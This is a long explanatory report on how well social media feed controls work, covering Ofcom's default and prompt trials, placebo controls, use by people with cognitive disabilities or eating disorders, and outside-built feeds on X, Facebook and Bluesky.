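The default made a large difference. With one option pre-selected, 15% of people chose reduced content, compared with 42% when the other was pre-selected, although the second figure is less certain because those participants were not part of the original random assignment. Information had a smaller effect, partly because people rarely looked for it. When the examples were behind a "Learn more" link, only five people in the group with nothing pre-selected clicked it, and 73% of people who could skip the tutorial did so.

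Ofcom had expected people to correct a choice that the default had made for them, but they were no more likely to change it than anyone else. Shakhina and colleagues suggest that some people had no strong preference between the two settings, and might have preferred a more specific control, such as hiding individual posts. About 85% of people kept their first choice under each default, so a company can't conclude that users would have chosen a default just because most of them keep it.

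In a second trial, Ofcom tested whether prompts would get people to check their settings while browsing. All 3,602 participants started with the "All content types" setting. Without a prompt, 4% checked their settings, compared with 17% to 23% of those who saw one. Telling people that checking took just two steps worked better than telling them they were in control of their feed. The most effective prompt gave the two-step message after someone had disliked a sensitive post, and 25% of people who saw it checked their settings.

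Most people who checked the setting left it alone or changed it back. Only 7% to 13% of those who saw a prompt finished with reduced content. Ofcom is more confident in the differences between designs than in the exact percentages, because a mock network can't fully reproduce how people behave on a real one.

Children also tend to keep protective defaults. In Ofcom's *Boosting Children's Safety Online* (2025), 69% kept "don't recommend harmful content" when it was pre-selected. Ofcom's *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026) reports that about half ended up with that setting when nothing was pre-selected. The 2026 trial extended this work to location sharing, direct messages and suggestions for expanding a user's network. Both children aged 13 to 17 and adults mostly kept the safer settings, though Ofcom warns that pressure from friends could change this on a real platform.

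### Seeing whether it worked

After using a control, people often can't tell whether it has done anything. Greenberg, on the technology news site DIGIT, reported an Ofcom survey in which almost half of those who had used content controls said their experience hadn't changed. Another 38% said it had improved, and 2% said it had got worse. Some controls may have failed, while others may have worked too gradually for people to notice.

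People can also believe that a control works when it doesn't. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a Twitter feed with a slider that was supposed to adjust how popular the posts were. For some participants, the slider put the posts in a random order. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. The fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. When a control produced unexpected results, people often blamed themselves, as some YouTube users in Mozilla's survey did.

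A larger experiment found a much weaker effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), 762 US adults browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a working popularity slider, some had a fake one, some had no slider, and some had a button that only swapped the first two threads. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale.

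The original experiment may have exaggerated the placebo effect because it showed people only ten posts at a time. Moving the slider, even the fake one, brought up new posts, which was a real benefit. In the later experiment, people could see more posts just by scrolling. Only about 30% of those with a slider used it, and any increase in satisfaction was limited to them. A fake control therefore seems able to make people happier with their feed, but perhaps not by much.

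Even so, the later experiment shows why feeling in control is poor evidence of having control. Using the fake slider raised the estimated chance that someone would feel in control from 8% to 12%, and the working slider had no clear advantage over it. To show that a button works, a platform therefore has to show that the feed changed, not just that users find the button empowering. The same applies to research prototypes such as Pilot. All seven participants in its first study felt they had more control than on their usual platforms, but Goyal and colleagues treat this as a comment on how a short session felt, not as evidence of lasting results.

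The experiments don't show how long people would keep believing in a fake control, such as the placebo resets that New York accuses TikTok of using. Someone who keeps seeing unwanted videos for weeks might lose faith in the control or conclude that they had used it wrongly.

### Doing it again

Many feed controls need more than one attempt. Two participants interviewed by Li and colleagues said they had to press "Not interested" several times before they saw much less of something. One of them suspected that the platform was cutting back slightly to test whether users noticed. The disappointing results led this participant to use the button less, which would make it even less likely to work.

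Word mutes need upkeep too. One of the TikTok users filtered about seven wedding-related words, including "engaged", "bride" and "bridesmaids". The filter worked on those words, but wedding videos with other hashtags still appeared. Another participant blocked a creator, who then came back with a new account.

Some people eventually give up. Of the 34 people in the Chinese study, 12 had stopped using an app or switched to another when their recommendations became repetitive or irrelevant. Three had turned personalisation off but turned it back on because the posts became less interesting. One of the TikTok users deleted the app after failing to get rid of videos about "perfect" lifestyles.

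People also have to remember what they have done. In the Facebook study, 86% of participants had unfollowed someone, but their memories of doing so were often wrong. One said they refused to unfollow people, then found several on their list of unfollowed people. Another was surprised to find their mother there. Hsu and colleagues also mention earlier research in which people had set their Facebook feed to chronological order and didn't know Facebook had later switched it back.

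### How cognitive disability could affect each step

None of these studies was designed to test people with cognitive disabilities, so much of what we can say about this group is inference. Some direct evidence about social media comes from participatory design, in which the people who will use a product help to design it. In *So, I Can Feel Normal* (2023), Lim and colleagues worked with adults with traumatic brain injury to develop ideas for making Facebook easier to use. Participants described being overloaded by the interface, comparing themselves with others and worrying about how they came across after their injury. Their accounts are good evidence that a crowded interface is a barrier, but they don't show how often people with brain injuries manage to mute a word or find a setting.

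The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, has published a guide called *Making Content Usable for People with Cognitive and Learning Disabilities*. The guide recommends clear language, designs that help people focus, easy ways to correct mistakes, and processes that don't rely on memory. It isn't a binding standard, and it covers websites and apps in general. Applying its advice to feed controls is reasonable but doesn't replace testing them.

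Small difficulties at each step can add up. Suppose one person has a 90% chance of completing each of the six steps, and another has a 75% chance. If the steps are independent, their chances of completing all six are:

0.90⁶ ≈ 53%

0.75⁶ ≈ 18%

The second person is only slightly less likely to complete any one step, but about a third as likely to complete the whole process. The figures are invented, and real difficulties would overlap, but the example suggests that removing a step could help more than making it a little easier.

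**Memory.** Brain injury and dementia can make it hard to remember a setting. Someone who mutes a relative during an argument and then forgets may think the relative has stopped posting or has cut off contact. A snooze avoids this by ending automatically, but the posts may then seem to come back for no reason. Redesigned menus could be especially difficult for people who rely on a familiar routine, since Facebook's new page seemed to slow down even general users.

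**Abstract labels.** A person with an intellectual disability may find it hard to understand what "sensitive content" covers or what "Not interested" will change. Users in general also have trouble with such labels, and few open the explanations. A label such as "Hide this person's posts" describes a result the user can see. An accurate label is harder to write for a button that only influences ranking, such as "Not interested", because "Stop showing me this" would overstate what the button does.

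A person with ADHD may open an app to change a setting, see an interesting video and forget about the setting. If the video keeps playing while their attention is elsewhere, the platform may also count the extra viewing as interest. A button on the post itself takes fewer steps to reach than a setting. Prompts could remind people to finish changing a setting, but each prompt is another interruption.

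**Finding words.** Someone with aphasia may know what they want to avoid but be unable to recall or spell the words for a mute list. The participant who filtered wedding videos had to think of several related words and still missed some. Typing a request in ordinary language could be harder still. Choosing from words or pictures already in a post should be easier for many people, because they only have to recognise the right one. Pilot's clickable words and topics work like this, although Goyal and colleagues designed them for general users. Aphasia can also affect reading, so some people would need pictures or spoken labels.

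Cognitive disabilities vary widely from person to person, and many people have more than one, so a diagnosis is a poor guide to which controls someone can use. Researchers could learn more by asking people with different abilities to mute a subject, then checking a week later whether they remember the mute, can tell whether it worked and can undo it.

### Making controls easier to use

A good default is the most promising remedy for people who find settings difficult because it removes most of the steps. Ofcom's trials show that defaults strongly influence general users, but not whether people with cognitive disabilities are happier with the result. But a bad default is most harmful to people who struggle to change it. For example, a filter for "sensitive" posts might hide frank descriptions of living with a brain injury along with the violence it was meant to remove. Showing people a few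 examples and asking them to choose gives them more control, but requires more reading.

Hsu and colleagues recommend putting controls next to whatever they affect, adding a search box for settings, offering several routes to the same setting and showing fewer settings on each page. These suggestions can conflict, because several routes help people who think about settings in different ways, but the extra links can add clutter. A search box is much less useful to people who can't recall the name of a setting.

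Visible confirmation could help with memory and uncertainty. In the first Pilot study, three of the seven participants said that seeing the feed change right after an edit gave them confidence and encouraged them to continue. This worked best for filters, whose effects were obvious, and least well for weights, which only changed the order of posts. One participant said that people who use social media to relax don't want to think about settings while they do it, so the controls should be easy to dismiss.

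For a soft signal, the app would need to report its later effect. A message such as "You asked for fewer diet videos last week. You saw 4, down from 15" would be more informative than a tick that appears when the user presses a button. It should count the videos shown, since the placebo experiments suggest that a control that does nothing may reassure people. A plain list of muted words and people, with pictures and a large "undo" button, would also help users who forget what they have set. These proposals are untested, and another message could make the app more confusing for some people.

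A trusted person could help with almost every step. A friend or support worker might suggest words to mute, find the right menu and check a month later whether the feed had improved. This is probably the most flexible remedy, because a helper can adapt to the person more than a standard menu can. But it gives the helper power over what the person sees. A parent might block an adult son's friends, or a carer might remove posts about sex, politics or complaints about care services. The person might never find out, because filters usually leave no trace of what they hide.

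Helpers can also learn private things from a feed, because recommendations may reveal a person's health worries, sexuality or plans to move out. If the helper and user share an account, the platform may treat the helper's activity as the user's own. One of the TikTok users traced months of videos about antibiotics to a friend who had borrowed their phone for a search.

A safer arrangement would let the user invite a helper, see every change the helper suggests and end the helper's access at any time. The helper could propose a mute without seeing the user's messages or viewing history, and the app could ask the user in plain language whether to approve it. Some people with advanced dementia or severe brain injuries may not be able to make that decision even with support. Any restrictions others set for them should be narrow and regularly reviewed, because restrictions that make a feed less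 upsetting could also cut them off from people they want to hear from.

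## People trying to avoid distressing content

A control that removes most posts on a subject works well for someone bored with football, who loses a few seconds to each football video that gets past the filter. It may do little for someone recovering from an eating disorder, who may spend the rest of the evening thinking about one video of a stranger's meals.

Distress also makes the controls harder to use. People often look longer at things that upset them, and a ranking system that counts viewing time may treat this as interest. To mute a word, a bereaved parent has to type the word they are trying not to think about. People can use a "not interested" button only after the upsetting post appears on the screen.

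*#ForYou?*, a 2024 experiment in which women watched pro-anorexia TikTok videos, concluded that even a short period of viewing worsened body image. It didn't show how long the change lasted.

### What TikTok shows people with eating disorders

*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) compared the feeds of 42 people with eating disorders, about three-quarters of whom had anorexia, with those of 49 healthy people. Participants downloaded their own data from the app, so the researchers could analyse 1.03 million videos that TikTok had delivered over a month without relying on anyone's memory.

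The table shows how much more likely TikTok was to deliver four kinds of video to people with eating disorders. The percentages come from *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, a psychotherapist's article that quotes the results.

| Type of video | Increase | Roughly how many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 146% | 2.5 |
| Dieting | 335% | 4.4 |
| Exercise | 142% | 2.4 |
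| "Toxic" (similar to pro-anorexia) | 4,343% | 44 |

The last figure is less extreme in absolute terms. *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) examined a month of TikTok data from 42 people with eating disorders, probably the same group. On average, TikTok delivered 5,871 videos to each person, of which 39 had pro-eating-disorder hashtags, or slightly more than one a day. The median was 13.5, though such videos made up 20% of one person's feed.

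Even a large reduction may not be enough. If a control removed 88% of the 39 videos, matching the best result from the YouTube audits, about five a month would still get through. If it removed 11%, as in Mozilla's experiment, about 35 would.

People with eating disorders were only slightly more likely to "like" dieting videos, but much more likely to receive them. The review *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026) takes this as a sign that TikTok responds to passive signals such as watch time. If so, not liking these videos will do little to keep them out of a user's feed. Searches and follows could also have contributed to the difference in what people received.

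The comparison can't show that TikTok made anyone ill. People with eating disorders may watch more of these videos because of their illness, and the videos may then make the illness worse. In the 2024 study, people with more heavily skewed feeds tended to have more severe symptoms. The 2026 analysis found no significant link between symptoms and the number or share of pro-eating-disorder videos, but it was too small to detect a modest one. According to the review, it is still unclear whether long-term TikTok use worsens eating disorders.

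The people with eating disorders used TikTok about as much as the healthy group but found it much harder to stop, which suggests that screen time is a poor measure of the problem.

### Meta's study of teenagers on Instagram

Meta's researchers found a similar pattern on Instagram, according to an internal document described in Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025). According to Deccan Chronicle's account of the story, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then examined samples of what those teenagers saw over three months.

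For the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies, "eating disorder adjacent" posts made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. This category included posts that prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, posts that judged body types, and posts about disordered eating. A broader category of posts on mature themes, risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering made up 27% of what the first group saw and 13.6% of what the others saw.

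Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish the causal direction. Instagram may have made some teenagers feel worse, and others who already felt bad may have looked for the posts. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who reviewed the research for Reuters, called the methods robust and said the results supported the idea that Instagram was feeding vulnerable teenagers more harmful content. The study is good evidence that these teenagers saw more harmful content, but weaker evidence of why they saw it.

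The study also found that Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the "sensitive" content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. Meta had designed those tools to catch posts that broke its rules, and most of this material did not. A control that relies on software to recognise such posts can't remove the ones it misses.

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the document showed the company's commitment to improving its products. Stone added that Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content it showed to teenagers on Instagram since July 2025.

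### Testing how a feed responds to distressing posts

Test accounts avoid part of the causal problem, because researchers decide what each account does. For *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) wrote software that operated TikTok on an Android phone. It combined each video's description with a transcript of its speech, and a language model scored how closely the text matched a chosen topic and how negative it was. The software liked videos that scored highly enough and skipped the rest.

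Each run lasted at least 100 videos and continued until the software had liked four of the last ten. The software then skipped the next 50 videos, whatever they showed, as a test of whether the topic would persist. A control account skipped every video from the start.

One account liked sad videos about mental health, on subjects including depression, bereavement, body image and self-harm. By the 125th video, TikTok had shown it twice as many of these videos as the control account. By the end of the skipping phase, after 50 skips in a row, TikTok had shown it three times as many, so skipping had not undone the effect of the likes.

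The result is from a single run, so some of the difference could be chance. Kaplan and colleagues found that skipping usually did reduce a topic on TikTok, but they followed their accounts for 200 videos or more. AutoLike doesn't show what happens when someone watches a distressing video without liking it. Although Le and colleagues designed the tool with harmful content in mind, none of the eight runs targeted eating disorders or self-harm specifically, and their classifier had trouble recognising some videos on each subject.

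Another account liked sad videos on any topic, and TikTok showed it no more sad videos than it showed the control account. Le and colleagues suspect that TikTok's system responds more to a video's topic than to its mood. If they are right, someone who wants hopeful posts about depression may find it hard to avoid despairing ones.

### When part of a person wants to look

Some people can't easily stop looking at the posts they want to avoid. *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’* (Parnell, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 30 people in the UK about eating disorders and social media. It analyses the 17 interviews in which people discussed TikTok's effects on them, all with women aged 18 to 25 who had experience of an eating disorder or disordered eating.

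Several people described a compulsion to watch distressing videos, which one called "morbid curiosity". Another held down on an unwanted video and pressed "not interested", but only after opening the account that had posted it, so TikTok could have recorded both interest and refusal. A third said she understood that watching would bring more of the same but still couldn't scroll past, so knowing how the ranking works may offer little protection.

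One participant said she needed to mute and block things while she was in a "healthy sort of state of mind". This is a reason to prefer controls that keep working after a single decision. A muted word stays muted when the person feels worse, whereas a "not interested" button depends on them making the right choice each time a video appears.

Parnell and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews show what using TikTok felt like to these women, not how its system works. Padgett reports in *TikTok can trap young people in an 'abusive relationship'* that TikTok objected to the findings in a statement to the British radio station LBC, saying they came from a small number of interviews covering many platforms and were not representative. The objection about size is fair, but the one about platforms is weaker because the researchers left out the 13 people who had not discussed TikTok's effects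 on them.

Clinicians have little tested advice to offer. In their review, Griffiths and colleagues suggest pressing "Not Interested", blocking creators and refreshing the feed, but warn that no one has shown that these steps help people with eating disorders. The closest evidence comes from Kaplan and colleagues' test accounts, where pressing the button on fitness videos usually reduced the number shown. However, their test involved pressing it every time, which an unwell person may be unable to do.

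### Break-ups, pregnancy loss and grief

After a loss, people often see distressing content because the platform's records still reflect their earlier life. Pinter, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Am I Never Going to Be Free of All This Crap?*, interviewed 19 people who had come across upsetting posts about former partners. Unfriending or blocking an ex did not necessarily prevent this, because reminders also came through mutual friends, the ex's relatives, friend suggestions, and Facebook's feature for resurfacing old photos.

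Reminders of an ex can come from the people and events around the relationship, while most account controls apply to one person at a time. To remove them all, someone might have to mute the ex's sister, several shared friends and the ex's new partner, whose name they would rather not know. Muting shared friends could also cut the person off from the people most likely to offer support.

Pregnancy loss presents a similar difficulty. Someone who has spent months reading about pregnancy and looking at prams has given a platform strong evidence of an interest in babies, and that evidence remains if the pregnancy ends. Andalibi and Garcia's *Sensemaking and Coping After Pregnancy Loss* (2021) describes how people who had lost a pregnancy went online to have their feelings recognised, and how what they found there could help with this or disrupt it.

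Muting "pregnant" would be a crude solution. On Instagram, it would hide only suggested posts, so a friend's announcement would still appear. On X, it would hide the announcement if it used that word, but not an ultrasound picture captioned "Coming in May". It would also hide a post beginning "I was pregnant this time last year", which might be from someone in the same situation.

Someone who is grieving may want to look through a dead parent's photos on a quiet evening but not come across one in the feed at work. Mutes with an end date are useful for predictable occasions such as Mother's Day, but setting one means thinking about the occasion beforehand. Turning off resurfaced memories is probably better when the reminders come from the user's own past, because a word mute may not cover that feature and an old photo may have no caption.

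### Advertisements that keep coming

Advertisements can bring back a subject that someone has removed from the rest of the feed. For *The Distressing Ads That Persist*, Gak, Olojo and Salehi (2022) interviewed people with histories of disordered eating, who said weight-loss ads lowered their self-esteem and worsened their anxieties about food and exercise. Gak and colleagues attribute the harm partly to how long personal data lasts, since an old interest in dieting can keep attracting ads after someone has begun to recover. They also blame simplistic ideas of relevance, under which a person's vulnerability can count as a reason to show them a product.

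Other evidence suggests that the experience is fairly common. In *Recovery in a disordered world*, the UK eating disorder charity Beat reports that 64% of the 182 people it surveyed, all with experience of eating disorders, felt that harmful ads targeted them personally. Some thought that searching for help with their eating disorder had led to the ads. In Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people*, some of the 31 UK adults interviewed said that engaging with posts about eating disorders had brought them many ads for diets and fitness.

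Neither the interviews nor the survey can show why a particular ad appeared. For example, an advertiser may have targeted all women under 30, regardless of their history. The ads are equally hard to avoid either way. Word mutes may not cover ads, so people may need separate advertising settings as well.

### Tests of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers

Instagram automatically applies protective settings to teenagers through its Teen Accounts. Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds* quotes a Meta statement that 97% of teenagers aged 13 to 15 kept the default restrictions. Their protection therefore depends largely on whether the defaults work.

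Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee turned whistleblower, tested these tools with academic researchers and campaign groups and published the results in September 2025 as *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*. The team used test accounts to check 47 of the safety tools Meta had announced. It judged that 30 were ineffective or no longer available, nine were useful but limited, and eight worked as described. AP News' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises* (2025) quotes the report's description of the safety measures as "woefully ineffective".

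Meta replied that the report misrepresented its efforts and misstated how the tools worked. The company said that teenagers with the protections saw less sensitive content and received less unwanted contact.

Béjar and Meta could both be partly right. A tool can reduce sensitive posts on average and still fail when a tester looks for a way around it. The count of 30 also combines tools that didn't work with tools that Meta had withdrawn, and many of the 47 concern messages, contact from strangers or time limits instead of the feed, so it doesn't mean that 64% of Instagram's feed controls fail. Béjar's partners included groups that campaign for tighter regulation, and Meta had an interest in defending its product. Meta's reply would have been more convincing if the company had published how much less sensitive content teenagers saw and how it measured this.

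### Warnings and removal

Platforms sometimes put a warning on a distressing post instead of removing it. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023) combined the results of experiments on warnings in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes*. Overall, warnings didn't change how people felt when they saw the material, but made them feel worse while they waited for it. Warnings also didn't reliably lead people to avoid the material, and in some circumstances made them more likely to look at it.

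These findings provide little evidence about mutes. With a warning, people know that something upsetting is there and have to decide whether to look. When a mute removes a post completely, they have no anxious wait and no decision to make. Mastodon's filters can show a warning or remove the post. For someone with the "morbid curiosity" that Parnell and colleagues describe, hiding the post completely is probably better, because a warning might tempt them to look.

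Someone who mutes every reminder of a car crash for years might make it harder to recover, because long-term avoidance can keep fear going. For this reason, therapists often treat anxiety and post-traumatic stress by helping people gradually face what they fear. But a feed is a poor substitute for therapy, since it shows reminders at random and without support. The argument for facing what one fears is also much weaker for pro-anorexia videos, which can encourage the illness as well as remind people of it.

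### The support that filters can hide

Many people with eating disorders find both help and harm in the same online spaces. In a survey by Beat, 77% of respondents thought online spaces could be positive for people with eating disorders. Some people interviewed for the Loughborough study sought out supportive posts, which one described as "that little boost that everything's ok".

Experiments also suggest that some videos benefit viewers. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* (Kruger, Pruscino and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 articles on TikTok and body image. Five reported that videos about accepting one's body or valuing what it can do may have benefits, including greater body satisfaction and self-compassion. None of the experiments on these videos found harm, but most research in the field involved young women, and few studies followed people over time.

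Posts labelled as recovery content do not reliably support recovery from an eating disorder. Griffiths and colleagues analysed 250 TikTok posts with recovery hashtags and found that 58% had features that supported recovery, while 50% had features that reinforced the disorder. Many had both. One common type showed photos of a person's body before and after recovery, which may be meant to encourage viewers but can lead them to compare weights.

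People who received more recovery videos also received more pro-eating-disorder videos, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean that ranking people by either kind of video gave the same order). The correlation was still 0.81 after the researchers allowed for how many videos each person received. They can't tell which came first, or whether watching one kind led TikTok to recommend the other.

A list of muted words is a much cruder test than a reviewer's judgement, and even a platform's own reviewers can find it hard to tell supportive posts from harmful ones. According to Meta's *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts Bundle*, the company initially took down a post in which someone described their eating disorder to raise awareness. It also removed one image from a set in which a self-described mental health professional advised people on how to talk about thinness.

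### Muting diet words during recovery

Suppose a woman recovering from anorexia mutes "diet", "calories", "weight loss" and "anorexia" on TikTok. The table shows what would happen to some typical videos if the filter checked captions and hashtags for exactly those words.

| Video | What happens | Effect on her |
|---|---|---|
| A creator promotes a "weight loss" plan | Disappears | Intended protection |
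| A "what I eat in a day" video shows a very small breakfast | Still arrives | May prompt comparison |
| A gym video shows a very thin person and has no caption | Still arrives | May prompt comparison |
| A pro-anorexia video uses a misspelled hashtag | Still arrives | Possible harm |
| Someone explains how they stopped counting "calories" | Disappears | Lost support |
| A dietitian explains why a strict "diet" can be dangerous | Disappears | Lost advice |
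| Someone talks about enjoying what their body can do | Still arrives | Possible benefit |

TikTok's option to add similar words might catch the misspelled hashtag, but it could also hide more of the supportive videos. With or without it, the filter would not reliably catch the gym video, because the harmful content is visual.

The averages from Griffiths and colleagues give a rough idea of the trade-off. In a month, their participants received 139 recovery videos and 39 pro-eating-disorder videos. If her filter caught 60% of each, it would hide about 83 recovery videos and 23 pro-eating-disorder ones. If half of the recovery videos also reinforced the disorder, as in the sample of 250 posts, the hidden videos would divide as follows:

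Potentially harmful videos hidden = 23 + (83 ÷ 2) ≈ 65

Other recovery videos hidden = 83 ÷ 2 ≈ 42

She would still see about 16 pro-eating-disorder videos, roughly one every two days. The 60% figure is invented, and the 250 posts came from search results rather than anyone's feed, so the real balance could be quite different. Early in recovery, when a single video might set her back, she might reasonably accept losing 42 recovery videos to avoid 65 potentially harmful ones. Later, a shorter mute list might suit her better.

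She might recover some of the lost support by following a few accounts and reading them in a separate feed, if the filter doesn't apply there. Griffiths and colleagues caution that following recovery accounts is unlikely to work unless people also remove harmful material from their feeds. Half of the posts they sampled under recovery hashtags had features that reinforced the disorder, so she would do better to choose the accounts with a clinician than to rely on a hashtag.

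## Feed controls built by outsiders

Platforms decide which controls to offer, so a user who wants to push hostile political posts down the feed, or unfollow 800 accounts at once, may not have a button for it. Outside developers can sometimes provide one. They can't change a platform's ranking model, but their software can edit the feed it produces or change the account settings it uses. On networks designed to allow it, they can replace the ranking.

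| Design | What it changes | Effect in phone apps | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Posts the platform has already ranked and sent | Usually none | A change to the website, or legal threats |
| Automated account tool | Follows, mutes or other settings | Changes carry over | A ban, or legal threats |
| Custom feed on an open network | Which posts are gathered and how they are ordered | Works normally | An operator who gives up or runs out of money |

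A browser extension, such as an ad blocker, is a small program that can read and alter the web pages a person visits. An extension can change a feed by intercepting each batch of ranked posts and hiding or reordering some before the user sees them. It can easily demote a bad post, but it can't search the platform's full stock of posts for a better one.

### Reranking X from the browser

For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used an extension to rerank X feeds without the company's help. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the details.

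When a participant opened the For You feed, the extension intercepted a batch of about 35 posts and sent it to the researchers' server. A small, fast classifier picked out the political posts. The language model GPT-3.5 then checked each of these for eight attitudes:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
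- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- unwillingness to mix with the other party's supporters
- biased judgement of politicised facts

A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of the eight. Hostile posts made up about a third of the political posts in participants' feeds and 10.6% of all posts.

The server moved each hostile post down by its position × its score × 10. A post in third place with a score of five would drop 150 places. Participants could still reach it by scrolling far enough. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team left the posts in the feed because of possible concerns about censorship.

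The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the reranking began after the first three. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in a test that moved hostile posts down and 529 were in a separate test that added them near the top. Each test had its own control group, whose posts went through the same process but stayed in their original order. The table shows the differences from the control groups on 100-point scales.

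| Measure | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while browsing | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, while browsing | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, while browsing | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the two-point gain in warmth to about three years of change in American attitudes. But the effect is small and uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. The emotional effects were no longer significant in the survey after the experiment, and nobody measured whether the warmth lasted. The participants were all Democrats or Republicans who already saw a fair amount of politics on X, and the experiment took place during the presidential campaign.

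There is much stronger evidence that an outsider can change a feed. In the study, people who had hostile posts moved down in their feeds saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, said in Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) that the method "lets researchers and end users have that power". The team has released its code.

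In the experiment, though, only the researchers had that power. They decided what counted as hostile and randomly assigned people to feeds. Across all the groups, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. That is a good sign for the software's quality, but it also means users of such a tool might not notice if it stopped working or followed a rule they disliked.

### A longer test on three platforms

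*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the technique to Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. It compared the platforms' own feeds with five alternatives. Two reordered posts to favour qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added new posts: news from reliable sources, political posts likely to appeal to both parties, or posts that contradicted party stereotypes.

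On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X, so a platform can offer a gentler feed without losing much of its users' time.

People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that were shown added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news and being contradicted can be unpleasant, and that the new posts may have displaced ones people valued. Users may not choose the feed that researchers consider healthier, which is a reason to let people pick their own ranking rule.

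### Unfollow Everything

In 2020, British developer Louis Barclay spent days unfollowing every friend, group and page on Facebook by hand and found the effect "near-miraculous". Barclay then published Unfollow Everything, a free browser extension that automated this. It fetched the user's list of friends, groups and pages and had the browser send Facebook an unfollow request for each one. Users could still visit their friends' profiles.

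Thousands of people downloaded it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), the complaint in a later lawsuit, which gives one side's account. Barclay also worked with academics at the University of Neuchâtel in Switzerland to study whether people without a newsfeed spent less time on Facebook and were happier.

In July 2021, Facebook's lawyers ordered Barclay to take the tool down and gave him 48 hours to respond. They said it broke Facebook's terms by automating actions such as mass unfollowing. Facebook also permanently banned Barclay from Facebook and Instagram. In a second letter, the company offered to let him return if he agreed never again to distribute software that interacted with either service, and to pay at least $30,000 for any breach. Barclay had already withdrawn the tool, but he refused to sign.

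Facebook had some reason to restrict automation, since spammers also use software to follow and unfollow accounts in bulk. But Barclay's tool only sped up something Facebook already let people do. The company had also threatened the makers of Friendly, a browser that let people search their Facebook feed by keyword and sort it chronologically.

Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, designed a successor called Unfollow Everything 2.0. It would save an encrypted list of a user's follows on their device so the user could restore them later. Volunteers for an accompanying study would alternate between a week with the feed and a week without it.

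Zuckerman feared a similar threat, so on 1 May 2024 he sued Meta to establish that releasing the tool would be lawful. The suit relied on Section 230, a US law best known for protecting platforms from liability for what their users post. The law also protects people who provide tools for filtering out material that users find objectionable, and Zuckerman argued that a newsfeed could count as such material. If the court rejected that argument, he asked it to declare that the tool would break neither Meta's terms nor computer-access laws.

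The court dismissed the case on 22 November 2024 without deciding any of this. The judge considered the case premature because Zuckerman had not yet built the tool, according to EFF, a digital rights group that supported him. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Beats Immunity Suit From Maker of Facebook ‘Unfollow’ Tool*, the judge added that a ruling would have meant guessing how the finished software would work and which of Meta's terms it might affect.

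Zuckerman may file again, but the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented him, lists the case as concluded. He could presumably build the tool privately, which would take about six weeks according to the complaint, and return to court before releasing it. The tool might be less effective now than Barclay's was, because recommended posts could fill the emptied feed.

### Choosing a feed on Bluesky

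On Bluesky, outside developers can build feeds without permission or workarounds. Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, an open standard that makes public posts available as a continuous stream. An outside feed service reads the stream and stores the posts it might use. When someone opens the feed, Bluesky's servers send a request to the service, which returns an ordered list of post addresses. Bluesky then fetches the posts, and the app applies the user's mutes before displaying them.

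The rule behind a feed can be simple. The free tool feedbuilder, run by an AI agent, makes a feed of posts from the accounts a person follows, leaving out posts that contain words the person has listed. It can also limit how many posts each account contributes. In the earlier example of a busy account that took up a third of a chronological feed, a limit of three posts would cut its share to about 3%.

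MySky has a full ranking system that gathers posts from followed accounts, posts those accounts liked, posts on subjects the user has shown interest in, and popular posts. It scores each one for likely engagement and for how constructive it is. The two scores count equally by default, but users can change the balance. A panel explains why each post appeared. Jonathan Stray, who also led the three-platform experiment, reports in AT Protocol's *MySky* that more than 60,000 people used it daily in September 2026.

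Labellers are separate services that attach labels to posts or accounts. A user who subscribes to one can choose whether the app hides posts with a given label, covers them with a warning or shows them as usual. A labeller that examined images could help someone avoid photographs of spiders that have no caption, which a word mute would miss. The user depends on the labeller's judgement, and also on its speed, because a post can appear before anyone has labelled it.

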